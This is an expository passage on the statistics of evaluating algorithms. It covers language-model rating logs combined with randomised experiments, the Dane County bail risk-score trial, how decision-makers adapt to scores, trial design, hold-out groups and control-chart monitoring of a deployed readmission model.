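Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study the same combination for language models. Companies log which model people used and how they rated the result. But users often choose the model themselves, and whatever leads them to choose it can also affect their ratings.

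Suppose half of the users are generous raters who like short answers, and half are harsh raters who like long ones. The generous users would give model A 0.9 and model B 0.8, and the harsh users would give A 0.4 and B 0.6. If everyone uses the model they prefer, the logged ratings average 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. If models were assigned at random, A would average 0.65 and B 0.70, so the logged averages rank the models in the wrong order.

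Jin and Syrgkanis add a third source of data that medicine lacks. An evaluator can replay a stored prompt through any model and see what it would have written, whereas nobody can replay a patient's month without the appointment. The replays don't show how users would have rated the new text, and the experiment supplies that. The value of model a for prompt x is

q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)]

where M is the output when model a answers prompt x, and r(x, m) is the average rating that output m received for that prompt in the experiment.

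The ratings have to come from the experiment because chance decided who saw which output. In the log, mostly generous users rate the short answers. In the experiment, a short answer reaches generous and harsh users in the same proportions as a long one, so its average rating is fair. The evaluator then averages these ratings over the replayed outputs, and over prompts for the model's overall value. The formula doesn't use the log at all. It does need five assumptions:

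- The experiment assigns models by chance.
- The replays match what the model would have written in use, and the experiment includes ratings for outputs of the same kind. The result therefore covers only models that were in the experiment.
- The same user would give the same output the same rating, on average, in the log and in the experiment. This would fail if people judged a model more harshly when they hadn't picked it.
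- Once the prompt and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits don't affect the output. This usually fails in a longer conversation, where the user's replies shape what the model writes next.
- The prompts in the experiment come from the population of interest. Otherwise, the evaluator learns each model's value only for the kinds of prompts that the experiment included.

The log can still make the estimates more precise. In practice, the experiment contains too few ratings to average them for each output, so the evaluator fits a statistical model that predicts ratings from the text. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of fitting it. One test used 48 news articles with summaries by 20 language models, and each method had to pick the best model for each article. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen summary's score falls below the best summary's score. The table shows results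 over 48 combinations of settings.

| Method | How it uses the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Fits both sources together, with a weight chosen by checking against the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Doesn't use it | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Fits the log, then corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
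| Residual pooling | Fits the log, then pools both sources to model what is left over | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned representation | Uses extra labels in the log to summarise the text, then fits the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

No method was best in every setting, and the results depended heavily on the size of the experiment. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, using the randomised ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

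Which methods did best also depended on the definition of a good output. In a second test, the language models wrote fixes for software bugs, and the score reflected both whether the fix worked and features such as the size and focus of the change. The learned representation, the worst method for summaries, was among the best when the score depended mainly on those features, but methods that used the log's ratings did better when it depended mainly on whether the fix worked.

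The doubly robust correction could also increase error. When Jin and Syrgkanis estimated each model's overall value, the correction reduced the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.039 but nearly doubled the experiment-only method's, from 0.084 to 0.161. The 100 to 800 randomised ratings were spread across 20 models, which left only about 5 to 40 per model for estimating the correction.

The log-only method came second, but this doesn't show that confounded logs are safe, because Jin and Syrgkanis chose how strong the confounding was. They built both the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling one pool of stored outputs, using invented types of users. The summary scores came from a language model acting as judge. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any choice of model with a live randomised trial before deployment.

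## Randomising whether decision-makers see the algorithm

Live trials of decision-support algorithms often leave every decision to people and randomise whether they see the output. In one such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided at the first hearing after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail, which the person had to pay to go free. The judge saw a risk score in about half of the cases.

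The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, predicts whether a released person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses criminal history and age but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the three predictions with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled.

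| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends release, judge releases | 510 | 543 |
| Score recommends release, judge sets cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Score recommends cash bail, judge releases | 195 | 162 |
| Score recommends cash bail, judge sets it | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agrees with the score | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, but the score changed who had to pay. Where it recommended cash bail, the judge set it 52% of the time with the score and 43% without. Where it recommended release, the judge set cash bail 11% of the time with the score and 15% without.

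### Why the unseen errors cancel

The judge can err by releasing someone who then gets into trouble, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the records show the wrongful releases but not the needless bail decisions, so neither group's error rate is known. Randomisation still reveals the difference between the two groups' rates.

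Let M be the share of all cases that are wrongful releases, C the share that are correct releases and N the share that are needless bail decisions. Everyone who would cause no trouble on a signature bond falls into C or N, so C + N equals the share of such people, S. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, S is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. With 1 for the group with the score and 0 for the group without it,

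N₁ − N₀ = (S − C₁) − (S − C₀) = C₀ − C₁

The unknown S cancels. The difference in error rates is therefore

(M₁ + N₁) − (M₀ + N₀) = (M₁ − M₀) + (C₀ − C₁)

and the records contain every term on the right.

The same subtraction (136 − 48) gave the 88 extra needless appointments in the readmission example. That figure doesn't depend on how many patients would stay out of hospital without follow-up. If 250 in each group would have stayed out instead of 200, each group would have had 50 more needless appointments, and the difference would still be 88.

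An evaluator can do the calculation by counting each patient with an appointment as 0, each untreated patient who returns as 1, and each untreated patient who doesn't return as −1. The average is −4% in the group with the score (32 − 48 = −16 out of 400) and −8% in the group without it (104 − 136 = −32 out of 400), so the score raised the error rate by 4 percentage points. If a needless appointment matters half as much as a missed patient, the −1 becomes −0.5.

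In Dane County, showing the judge the score didn't significantly change the error rate for any of the three outcomes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. They also found no sign that seeing the score helped the judge to reject the right recommendations. The best rule they derived from the data for preventing new crime showed the score only for people at high risk on all three measures, and would lower the error rate by about 1 point.

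### Bounds on the score acting alone

A county might want to know whether the score would do better without the judge. The trial did not test this directly, because the judge made every decision. Replacing the judge with the score would change decisions only in the cases where the two disagreed, so the comparison depends on those cases.

The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score. In 195 of them, the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, so the records show which was right. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

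The rate of new violent crime across the whole trial was 5%. If it was also 5% among the 195, about 10 of them committed a violent crime after release. Cash bail would have been right for those 10 and unnecessary for the other 185, so the score would have made 175 more errors than the judge in these cases. The other 89 cases could all be errors by the judge or all errors by the score. Whatever the missing outcomes were, the score would therefore have made between 86 and 264 more errors than the judge, an error rate 9 to 28 percentage points higher.

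For any new crime, the rate was 25%. The same calculation gives 8 to 186 more errors, and sampling error could easily push the lower end below zero.

The actual analysis had a similar pattern. For new violent crime, the score alone would have had a significantly higher error rate than the judge, mainly because it would have set cash bail needlessly more often. For the other two outcomes, the answer depended on how much a needless bail decision matters relative to a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if a needless bail decision counts at least 1.63 times as much. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the score.

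The second group in the trial also helps narrow the range. Each case with an unknown outcome is a mistake by either the judge or the score, so it can move the difference by two errors. The 89 unknown cases in the group without the score therefore give a range 19 points wide. In the group with the score, the judge went against a recommendation to release only 70 times, so the range is 15 points wide. Because the two groups are alike, the evaluator can use the narrower range for both.

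### A judge who responds to the trial itself

The cancellation argument applies to the comparison of the judge's decisions in the two groups. The cases without a score still may not show how the judge would have decided if the score had never existed, and the cases with one may not show what would happen if the county always displayed it.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that one judge handled every case in the trial and saw the score only for even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half of the time. They model the probability that a judge follows the score when it conflicts with the judge's own view, and let that probability depend on the earlier cases in one of three ways:

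- Exposure: the judge follows the score more as it appears in a larger share of cases.
- Capacity: the judge follows it less as it raises more high-risk warnings.
- Trust: the judge follows it less as it makes more visible mistakes.

In a hypothetical trial, judges see the score in half of the cases. In 10 of every 100 cases overall, the score recommends cash bail for a person the judge would release without the score. The score never recommends release when the judge would set bail.

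| How the judge responds | Chance of following the score | Extra bail decisions per 100 cases with a score, in the trial | The same, if every case had a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20%, plus 0.4 points for each 1% of past cases with a score | 4 | 6 |
| Capacity (half of all scores are warnings) | 50%, minus 0.4 points for each 1% of past cases with a warning | 4 | 3 |
| Trust (a quarter of all scores are wrong) | 45%, minus 0.4 points for each 1% of past cases with a visible mistake | 4 | 3.5 |

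The trial gives the same result for all three judges, but displaying the score every time would have a larger effect on one of them and a smaller effect on the other two. More cases from the same trial wouldn't reveal which judge the county has.

The first analysis of the Dane County trial tested for spillover, where one case's assignment affects the decision in another, and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't detect the behaviour they model. It checked whether the order of earlier cases with and without a score made a difference. But after a few dozen cases, the share with a score settles near a half whatever the order, and the judge's tendency to follow the score settles too.

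Raji and Liu also ran a simulation on the trial's data with several invented judges. In one version, two judges each saw the score in half of their cases. In another, one judge always saw it and the other never did. The choice between these designs changed the measured effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Lowering the threshold for recommending detention, which produced more warnings, shrank the measured effect, and making the recommendations more accurate increased it. Because these results follow from the behaviour built into the simulated judges, they show how far such behaviour could distort a trial's results, but not whether the real judge behaved that way.

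The simulation also puts the accuracy of the original recommendations, measured against what happened, at about 54%. That may help explain why the judge's closer agreement with the score did not reduce errors.

### Effects that change with use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that together describe how people adapt. The table illustrates them with invented figures for the hospital's clinicians in the sixth month of a trial.

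| Clinicians' experience by month six | Readmissions per 100 flagged patients |
|---|---|
| Never had the score | 38 |
| See the score for the first time this month | 34 |
| Have had the score every month | 29 |
| Had the score for five months, then lost it | 41 |

The global effect is the difference in readmissions between clinicians who have always had the score and those who have never had it, which here is 9 fewer readmissions. It is the sum of the immediate effect of first seeing the score (4 fewer) and the habituation effect of using it for longer (5 fewer). The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who have lost the score and those who never had it. Here it is 3 extra readmissions, which suggests that clinicians have become worse at judging patients unaided.

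Separating these effects helps a hospital decide what to do. If the score does harm at first but helps later, clinicians need practice before they use it on real patients. If the benefit fades, clinicians may have started to accept every alert or to ignore them all. Either habit could produce the same effects, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend also interviewing the users.

Few trials test for such changes. Using an AI tool for literature searches, Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance published from 2023 to mid-2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after the algorithm was removed. Three-quarters took place in laboratories or used invented cases.

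The proposed design, called a stepped double wedge, randomly assigns each clinician to one of several schedules. Some clinicians always have the score and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In any month, the trial has a group for each row of the table. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules, and therefore many clinicians.

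Randomising individual cases can't measure these effects without further assumptions, and it can give the wrong global effect. Suppose an algorithm recommends the right decision 80% of the time, and clinicians become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it if they see it in every case. The extra agreement raises the share of correct decisions by 12 points, because 80% of it is an improvement and 20% is a new mistake. If clinicians see the output in only half of the cases, they develop only half of the habit, and a long trial understates the benefit by 6 points.

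The double wedge removes this bias but gives less precise estimates. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of clinicians whose reliance grows in this way, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to have a smaller total error than randomising cases when the effect of the habit was 20 points, and at least 833 when it was 10. The median trial in their review had 89. Most trials are therefore too small for the double wedge to improve the estimate of the global effect, unless behaviour changes a great deal. At that size, its main advantage is that it measures the other three effects.

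### When the comparison group is affected too

The comparison group shows what happens without the algorithm only if the algorithm doesn't influence that group's decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and not others. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials, but the threats they list are useful for planning one. For example, participants in the comparison group may start using the tool informally after hearing about it from colleagues, or colleagues may pass on its output.

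In the hospital's trial, clinicians might find the score on another screen in a quarter of the cases where it should have been hidden. Readmissions in the hidden group would then fall from 152 to 143 of 400, and the measured effect would shrink from 36 prevented readmissions to 27. If the hospital logs who opened the score, it can correct for this by dividing 27 by 0.75, which gives 36. The correction assumes that hiding the score made no difference to patients whose clinicians found it anyway. The guidelines recommend reporting the uncorrected result as the main one and the corrected result as a check.

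Clinicians can learn from the score without breaking the trial's rules, and logs won't detect this. After seeing the score flag frail patients for a few weeks, they may book more appointments for frail patients whose score they can't see. If this moved the booking rate for patients with hidden scores halfway to the rate for patients with visible scores, the measured effect would fall to 18 prevented readmissions.

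Competition for limited places can have the opposite effect. Suppose the clinic has 400 appointments for both groups together. Clinicians who see the score book 320 of them, which leaves 80 for the hidden group instead of the usual 160. Readmissions in the hidden group rise from 152 to 176, and the trial appears to show that the score prevents 60 readmissions. But if the hospital displayed the score for everyone, each group of 400 patients would get 200 appointments. If the clinic shared these out in the same proportions as before, readmissions in each group would fall only from 152 to about 148. Most of the apparent benefit comes from taking appointments away from the comparison group.

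### Blinding and concealment

A clinician always knows whether a score is on the screen, so a display trial can't be fully blind. The Dane County trial relied on the arrested person not knowing whether the score was shown. Decision-makers without the tool may try harder to prove they don't need it, or lose motivation because others have it, and both reactions distort the comparison. Enthusiasm for a new tool can also make it look better than it will after a year.

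The guidelines recommend giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for one, so that the trial doesn't also test a better layout. Outcome assessors should not know which group they are assessing, and should receive the material in random order without identifying details. If someone can't be blinded, the trial report should say so.

Staff should also be unable to predict which cases will come with a score. Rules based on odd and even case numbers, as in Dane County, are easy to run and work as well as a coin toss if nobody can influence the numbers. But if a clerk who knows the rule can choose which file to open first, worrying cases may end up in one group. A random list that staff can't see avoids this.

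### Updates during the trial

Updating the algorithm halfway through a trial mixes the results of two versions, as it does in observational records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, and warns that suppliers may change models accessed over the internet without telling customers.

When the hospital can't prevent an update to the algorithm during a trial, how much the evaluator can still learn depends on the trial's design. If the trial randomises each case, both groups include patients from before and after the update, so the evaluator can analyse the two periods separately, with fewer patients in each. If clinicians start using the algorithm at staggered times, those who began early learned on the old version and those who began late know only the new one. The estimated habituation effect then combines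 the effect of longer use with the effect of having used the old version.

### Randomising cases, people or sites

Trials that randomise larger units avoid more contamination but need many more patients. In the hospital example, the score lowers readmissions from 38% to 29%. A trial that randomises case by case needs about 430 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The guidelines propose a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the number to about 730.

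*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) derives a formula for the smallest group that can reveal whether a prediction affects the outcome. For these two rates it gives 211. At that size the expected result only just reaches significance, so a trial would miss the effect about half the time. The paper's test also assigns predictions at random. In a hospital that would mean giving clinicians false scores, which is harder to defend than hiding genuine ones.

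Randomising clinicians or hospitals requires more patients because patients of the same clinician, or in the same hospital, tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if patients in the same unit are no more alike than patients in different units and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

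1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients in each unit and r is the correlation. The table assumes a correlation of 0.05 within clinicians and 0.02 within hospitals, which a real trial would have to estimate.

| What chance assigns | Patients per unit | Factor | Flagged patients per group | Units per group | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | 1 | 430 | 430 patients | Clinicians carry habits from one case to the next |
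| Clinicians | 40 | 2.95 | 1,270 | 32 clinicians | Colleagues talk and compete for appointments |
| Hospitals | 400 | 8.98 | 3,860 | 10 hospitals | A few unusual hospitals can sway the result |

Recruiting more patients from the same few hospitals soon adds little statistical power. If outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.02, a trial with fewer than nine hospitals per group would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the effect, however many patients each hospital contributed. An analyst who randomises hospitals but treats patients as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

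In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 189 of the 274 trials randomised people, 52 randomised decisions and 11 randomised groups of people. Of the trials that randomised people, 65 had each person work both with and without the algorithm, in random order. This design needs fewer people because each is compared with themselves. It works badly if using the algorithm changes how people decide afterwards, because those who had it first carry that change into their period without it.

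Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising groups or sites when decision-makers influence one another's opinion of the tool or compete for scarce resources such as intensive care beds. The hospital in the example would need to randomise whole clinics that don't share the 400 appointments with one another. If appointments are plentiful and clinicians rarely discuss scores, randomising clinicians is a reasonable compromise. Randomising cases suits a short trial, an algorithm that clinicians already know well, or a place with only one decision-maker.

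The result of a trial with one decision-maker may not apply to others. The standard error of 2.0 in Dane County reflects chance differences between cases, but not how a different judge would have responded to the score.

### Lasting hold-out groups

A hospital that adopts the algorithm after a trial usually loses its comparison group. It can keep one by continuing to hide the score for a small, randomly selected hold-out group. The comparison then stays up to date as patients and treatments change.

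The meaning of the comparison depends on whether the clinicians also see the score for other patients. If the hospital hides the score for one patient in ten, the same clinicians see it for the other nine, so they are used to having it. In the invented figures for month six, their patients are readmitted at a rate of about 29 per 100 with the score and 41 without it. The hold-out group would therefore suggest that the algorithm prevents 12 readmissions per 100 patients, although clinicians who had never used it would have only 9 more per 100 than those who always do. The figure of 12 is the number of extra readmissions per 100 patients the hospital would have if the system failed tomorrow. To estimate the benefit of adopting the algorithm, the hospital needs clinicians who have never used it, who become harder to find every year.

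A hold-out group also has to be large enough to justify the harm to its patients. To detect the original fall from 38% to 29%, the hospital would have to hide the score for about 250 patients while displaying it for 2,250. About 23 of the 250 would return to hospital who would have stayed out if the score had been displayed. Detecting a benefit that had shrunk to 3 points would take a hold-out group of about 2,300 patients, so a group of 250 would probably miss it.

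Equipoise ends once the trial has shown that the score helps, so a hospital with a hold-out group knowingly gives some patients worse care to monitor the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends offering the AI to the comparison group after a study, which a permanent hold-out group rules out. Defenders of hold-out groups can reply that an algorithm may stop working without anyone noticing and could then harm far more than 23 patients. That argument is stronger if the hospital has no other way to detect the failure, and if it has decided in advance which result would make it change or withdraw the tool.

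The hospital can reduce the harm in several ways, though most of them also reduce what it learns:

- It can set an end date, or run the hold-out group for a few weeks each year. It will then learn of a decline later.
- It can always display very high scores. It will then have no comparison for the patients with most to gain.
- It can rotate the hold-out group between clinics, so that no clinic goes without for long. Clinicians may then need time to readjust after each change.
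- It can give the hold-out group the previous version of the algorithm whenever a new one arrives. No patient goes without a score, but the hospital learns only whether the new version is better than the old one.

Consent is also difficult, because asking each patient whether to hide the score draws attention to it, and a patient who knows about the score may behave differently. The hospital could instead tell all patients that it sometimes switches off its prediction tools to check that they work, and let them opt out. It would then have to compare those who opt out with the rest, because the hold-out group would no longer represent all patients.

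A hold-out group loses out only if the algorithm helps. In Dane County, showing judges the score didn't measurably reduce errors, so the people whose judge decided without it lost nothing that the trial could detect. A county in that position would find it harder to justify showing the score to every judge than hiding it from some.

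## Monitoring a deployed algorithm with either kind of data

A trial or an adjusted study of records evaluates an algorithm during one period. Afterwards, the patient population changes, clinicians change their habits, and a software update may alter how the health record stores one of the algorithm's inputs. A hospital that keeps using the readmission algorithm therefore needs to find out quickly if the predictions get worse.

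Speed matters more in monitoring than in a single evaluation. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, the published version of their readmission study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) argue that monitoring should limit how many patients a faulty model reaches, as well as estimate how its performance has changed. When monitoring raises an alarm, a quality team looks for the cause and decides whether to repair the model or its input data.

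The data also arrive over time, so the hospital checks them repeatedly. If it ran an ordinary significance test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changed. Testing once a year avoids this, but could leave a faulty model in use for most of that year.

### Control charts

A control chart accounts for repeated checks of a model's performance. It plots a running statistic against a control limit and raises an alarm when the statistic first crosses the limit. The evaluator sets the limit so that the chance of an alarm over a stated period is small if the model still works. The chart's power is the chance that it raises an alarm after a real decline.

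Feng and colleagues use a version that E. S. Page published in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. For the PPV, the statistic after flagged patient t is

C(t) = max over s ≤ t of [(c − Y_s) + (c − Y_s+1) + … + (c − Y_t)]

where c is the lowest acceptable PPV and Y is 1 if a patient returned to hospital and 0 if not. Suppose for now that nobody has a follow-up appointment, so every outcome shows the untreated risk, and that c is 50%. Each flagged patient who returns then subtracts 0.5 and each one who stays out of hospital adds 0.5.

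| Flagged patient | Returned | c − Y | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | No | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | No | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | No | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Each new value on the chart is the previous value, or zero if that was negative, plus the patient's contribution. Replacing negative values with zero lets the chart handle a decline whose start date is unknown. Suppose the PPV is 50% for the first 1,000 flagged patients and then falls to 30%. After another 100 patients, the average PPV since launch is still 48%, but the chart's value has risen by about 20.

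If the hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 flagged patients, a fixed control limit would be about 62. A fall in the PPV from 50% to 30% adds 0.2 per patient, so the alarm would sound after roughly 310 more flagged patients. The hospital also has to wait 30 days to learn each patient's outcome.

### Three criteria and two kinds of data

In ordinary use, the simplest chart includes only patients who had no appointment. In the main example, 40% of these patients return, but the true rate is 50%. Each patient therefore adds 0.1 to the chart on average, and the alarm will eventually sound even if the algorithm has not got worse. For the NPV, the bias is in the opposite direction and can hide a decline.

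Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for an acceptable algorithm:

- Average performance: the PPV and NPV under each treatment stay above set thresholds.
- Subgroup performance: the PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds within each of several groups that the evaluator chose in advance.
- No overconfidence: in no subgroup is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance. A prediction of 70% is overconfident if the true risk is 50%, and so is a prediction of 30%.

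They test each criterion on observational records and on data from a lottery that assigns treatment. For the average PPV without follow-up, both charts use inverse propensity weighting. Each flagged patient contributes

c − N × Y / p

where N is 1 if the patient had no follow-up and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that such a patient goes without. The lottery fixes p, but with observational records the evaluator needs a preliminary study to estimate it. Clinicians use the algorithm for a while, and the evaluator only learns whom they treat before starting the chart.

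The evaluator must then keep checking that clinicians' follow-up habits have not changed. In the main example, clinicians follow up 90% of frail flagged patients, so each untreated frail patient has a weight of 10. If the follow-up rate fell to 80% and the evaluator kept the old weights, the estimated PPV would rise from 50% to 85%, which could hide a serious decline. If the rate rose to 95%, the estimate would drop to about 33% and cause a false alarm.

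Weighting also slows detection, because it makes the statistic noisier, which requires a higher limit. The table gives the formula's results for the fall in the untreated PPV from 50% to 30%, again with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 flagged patients.

| Who gets follow-up | Control limit | Flagged patients before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62 | 310 |
| Half, by equal lottery | 107 | 540 |
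| 90% of frail patients and 70% of others, by clinicians' choice | 240 | 1,200 |

The subgroup charts use the same weights but calculate the statistic separately for each group. They can detect a decline faster when it affects only one group, and the evaluator can give less weight to a group that clinicians almost always treat, or drop it. However, the hospital needs more data before launch to set a threshold for each group, and it must raise the thresholds to allow for the extra tests. The charts also lose power if the decline affects a group that cuts across the chosen ones.

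The overconfidence chart has no weights, because it compares each outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient actually received. A patient contributes

s × (predicted risk − Y) − δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and δ is the tolerance, 2 percentage points in the study. A frail patient without follow-up has a predicted risk of 70%, so they add 0.68 if they stay out of hospital and subtract 0.32 if they return. When the prediction is right, these average −0.02. If the true risk has fallen to 50%, they average +0.18 and the statistic climbs.

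| Criterion | Data | Assumptions | What the hospital needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Randomised | Positivity | Thresholds |
| Average PPV and NPV | Observational | Positivity, exchangeability | Thresholds and a preliminary study |
| Subgroup PPV and NPV | Randomised | Positivity | Subgroups, with thresholds for each |
| Subgroup PPV and NPV | Observational | Positivity, exchangeability | The same, and a preliminary study |
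| No overconfidence | Randomised | None | Subgroups and a tolerance |
| No overconfidence | Observational | Exchangeability | Subgroups and a tolerance |

Feng and colleagues rate the overconfidence chart as harder to interpret than the others, because its statistic is not a standard measure of performance. An alarm may also mean the algorithm was badly calibrated from the start, perhaps only in a small group.

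### The simulated comparison

Feng and colleagues trained an algorithm on 5,000 simulated patients, then kept it unchanged while they ran the charts on new ones. In the observational data, clinicians followed the algorithm closely. In the randomised data, their lottery assigned treatment, favouring the recommended one. If the algorithm expected follow-up to lower a patient's risk by 30 points, then by their formula the patient would have an 86% chance of getting follow-up from the clinicians and a 65% chance from the lottery.

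At time 500, with one patient arriving at each time point, the true risks suddenly changed. The twelve settings combined three choices:

- The change affected outcomes either with follow-up or without it.
- It affected all patients, a group with its own chart (about 40% of patients), or a group that didn't match any chart (about 35%).
- It was either 10 or 20 percentage points.

Each chart's limit allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points.

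The unadjusted chart detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but only because the chart's PPV had already dropped when clinicians began acting on the predictions. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the adjusted charts, the overconfidence chart was consistently the most powerful, and its advantage tended to grow when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients. Either the average or the subgroup chart ranked second, depending on how widespread the decline was and whether it fell within a charted group.

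Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, and slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up, because it altered the number of patients in each group. Suppose clinicians follow up 30 of every 100 patients and a lottery assigns 45 to follow-up. A change in the risk with follow-up then shows in 45 patients instead of 30, but a change in the risk without it shows in only 55 instead of 70. Moving patients from the common treatment to the rare one makes changes under the rare treatment easier to detect and changes under the common one harder. Randomisation also makes the weights less extreme, so it helped the average and subgroup charts more than the overconfidence chart, which has no weights and did about equally well on both kinds of data.

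Feng and colleagues therefore consider the overconfidence chart on observational records a reasonable choice for this algorithm. It was as fast as any adjusted chart and requires no randomisation, preliminary study or model of clinicians' habits. They add that the hospital may first have to recalibrate the algorithm.

### Where the recommended chart can fail

The simulation favoured the overconfidence chart in one respect. The change always moved true risks towards 50%, lowering those above it and raising those below, which is the kind of change this chart detects. If the untreated risk of frail patients instead rose from 70% to 90%, each untreated frail patient would subtract 0.22 on average and the chart would not signal. The PPV charts would miss it too, because the PPV would rise. Feng and colleagues did avoid one unfair advantage by setting the limits of the average and subgroup charts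 in a way that made them more sensitive than usual.

The test of a group without its own chart was also easy, because about 85% of that group, by the definitions in the appendix, belonged to the group that had one. A hospital that charts age groups could be much worse at detecting a decline that affects patients of every age who take a particular drug.

Which treatment is rare depends on the hospital. In the simulation, follow-up raised the risk of readmission for just over half of the patients, so clinicians who trusted the algorithm gave it to fewer than half of patients. In the main example, follow-up helps every flagged patient and clinicians give it to 80% of them. No follow-up is therefore the rare treatment, and a lottery would help detect errors in the predicted risk without follow-up sooner.

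This matters even for the overconfidence chart, because it counts both treatments together. Suppose the untreated risk of frail patients falls from the predicted 70% to 50%, while their risk with follow-up stays at the predicted 35%. Of every 200 frail patients, the 20 without an appointment add 0.18 each to the statistic, and the other 180 subtract 0.02 each. Both totals are 3.6, so the statistic doesn't climb, and the alarm sounds no more often than the permitted false-alarm rate despite a 20-point error in the predicted untreated risk. If a lottery gave patients an equal chance of either treatment, the statistic would rise by about 16 per 200 frail patients.

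A separate chart for untreated frail patients would solve this, but slowly. At the same false-alarm rate as before, it would need about 1,400 flagged patients to detect the fall, compared with about 630 under an equal lottery. If clinicians followed up every frail patient, that chart would have no data. The overconfidence chart doesn't need positivity to avoid false alarms, but no chart can detect errors in predictions of untreated outcomes for a group in which everyone is treated.

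Exchangeability is the remaining condition. Suppose half of the frail patients live alone and have an untreated risk of 80%, while the other half have a risk of 60%. Nobody records who lives alone, but clinicians notice, and they follow up 95% of the patients who live alone and 85% of the others. As a result, 65% of the untreated frail patients return. The predicted untreated risk of 70% is right on average for all frail patients, but a chart for the untreated ones climbs by 0.03 per patient until it raises a false alarm.

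### Monitoring changes from a baseline

A hospital can tolerate some bias from clinicians' treatment choices if it monitors changes in an algorithm's performance rather than its absolute level. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues use a chart that tracks only untreated patients and checks whether the relationship between predicted risk and outcomes has changed since the start. They prove that the evaluator can ignore how clinicians choose treatment if exchangeability holds, or if the bias from their choices stays constant.

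In the example, the baseline would be the 65% recorded among untreated frail patients. If every frail patient's risk fell by 10 points, the recorded rate would fall to 55%, and the constant 5-point gap would cancel out. But if clinicians stopped noticing who lived alone and followed up 90% of all patients, the recorded rate would rise to 70% although nobody's risk had changed. Such changes in clinicians' behaviour are likely soon after launch, while they are still deciding how far to trust the algorithm.

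In simulations where the decline was worst among patients with the highest predicted risk, stronger trust also generally delayed detection, because fewer of those patients went untreated. A weighted chart did poorly even with the true treatment probabilities, and it never detected the decline when trust was high.

Retraining also affects monitoring. After a small simulated decline, an algorithm that kept learning from new data corrected itself quickly, which delayed the alarm for a long time. After a large decline, it adapted too slowly to make much difference. When nothing had changed, repeated retraining caused false alarms in at most 20% of runs, against a target of 10%.

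Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also tested the chart on records from 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then kept it unchanged and used 200 patients as the baseline. They started monitoring in December 2019 with a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%, and the alarm sounded in late 2020. When they retrained the model continually and started monitoring in October 2020, there was no alarm, and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The two runs covered different periods, so they don't show that retraining prevented the decline.

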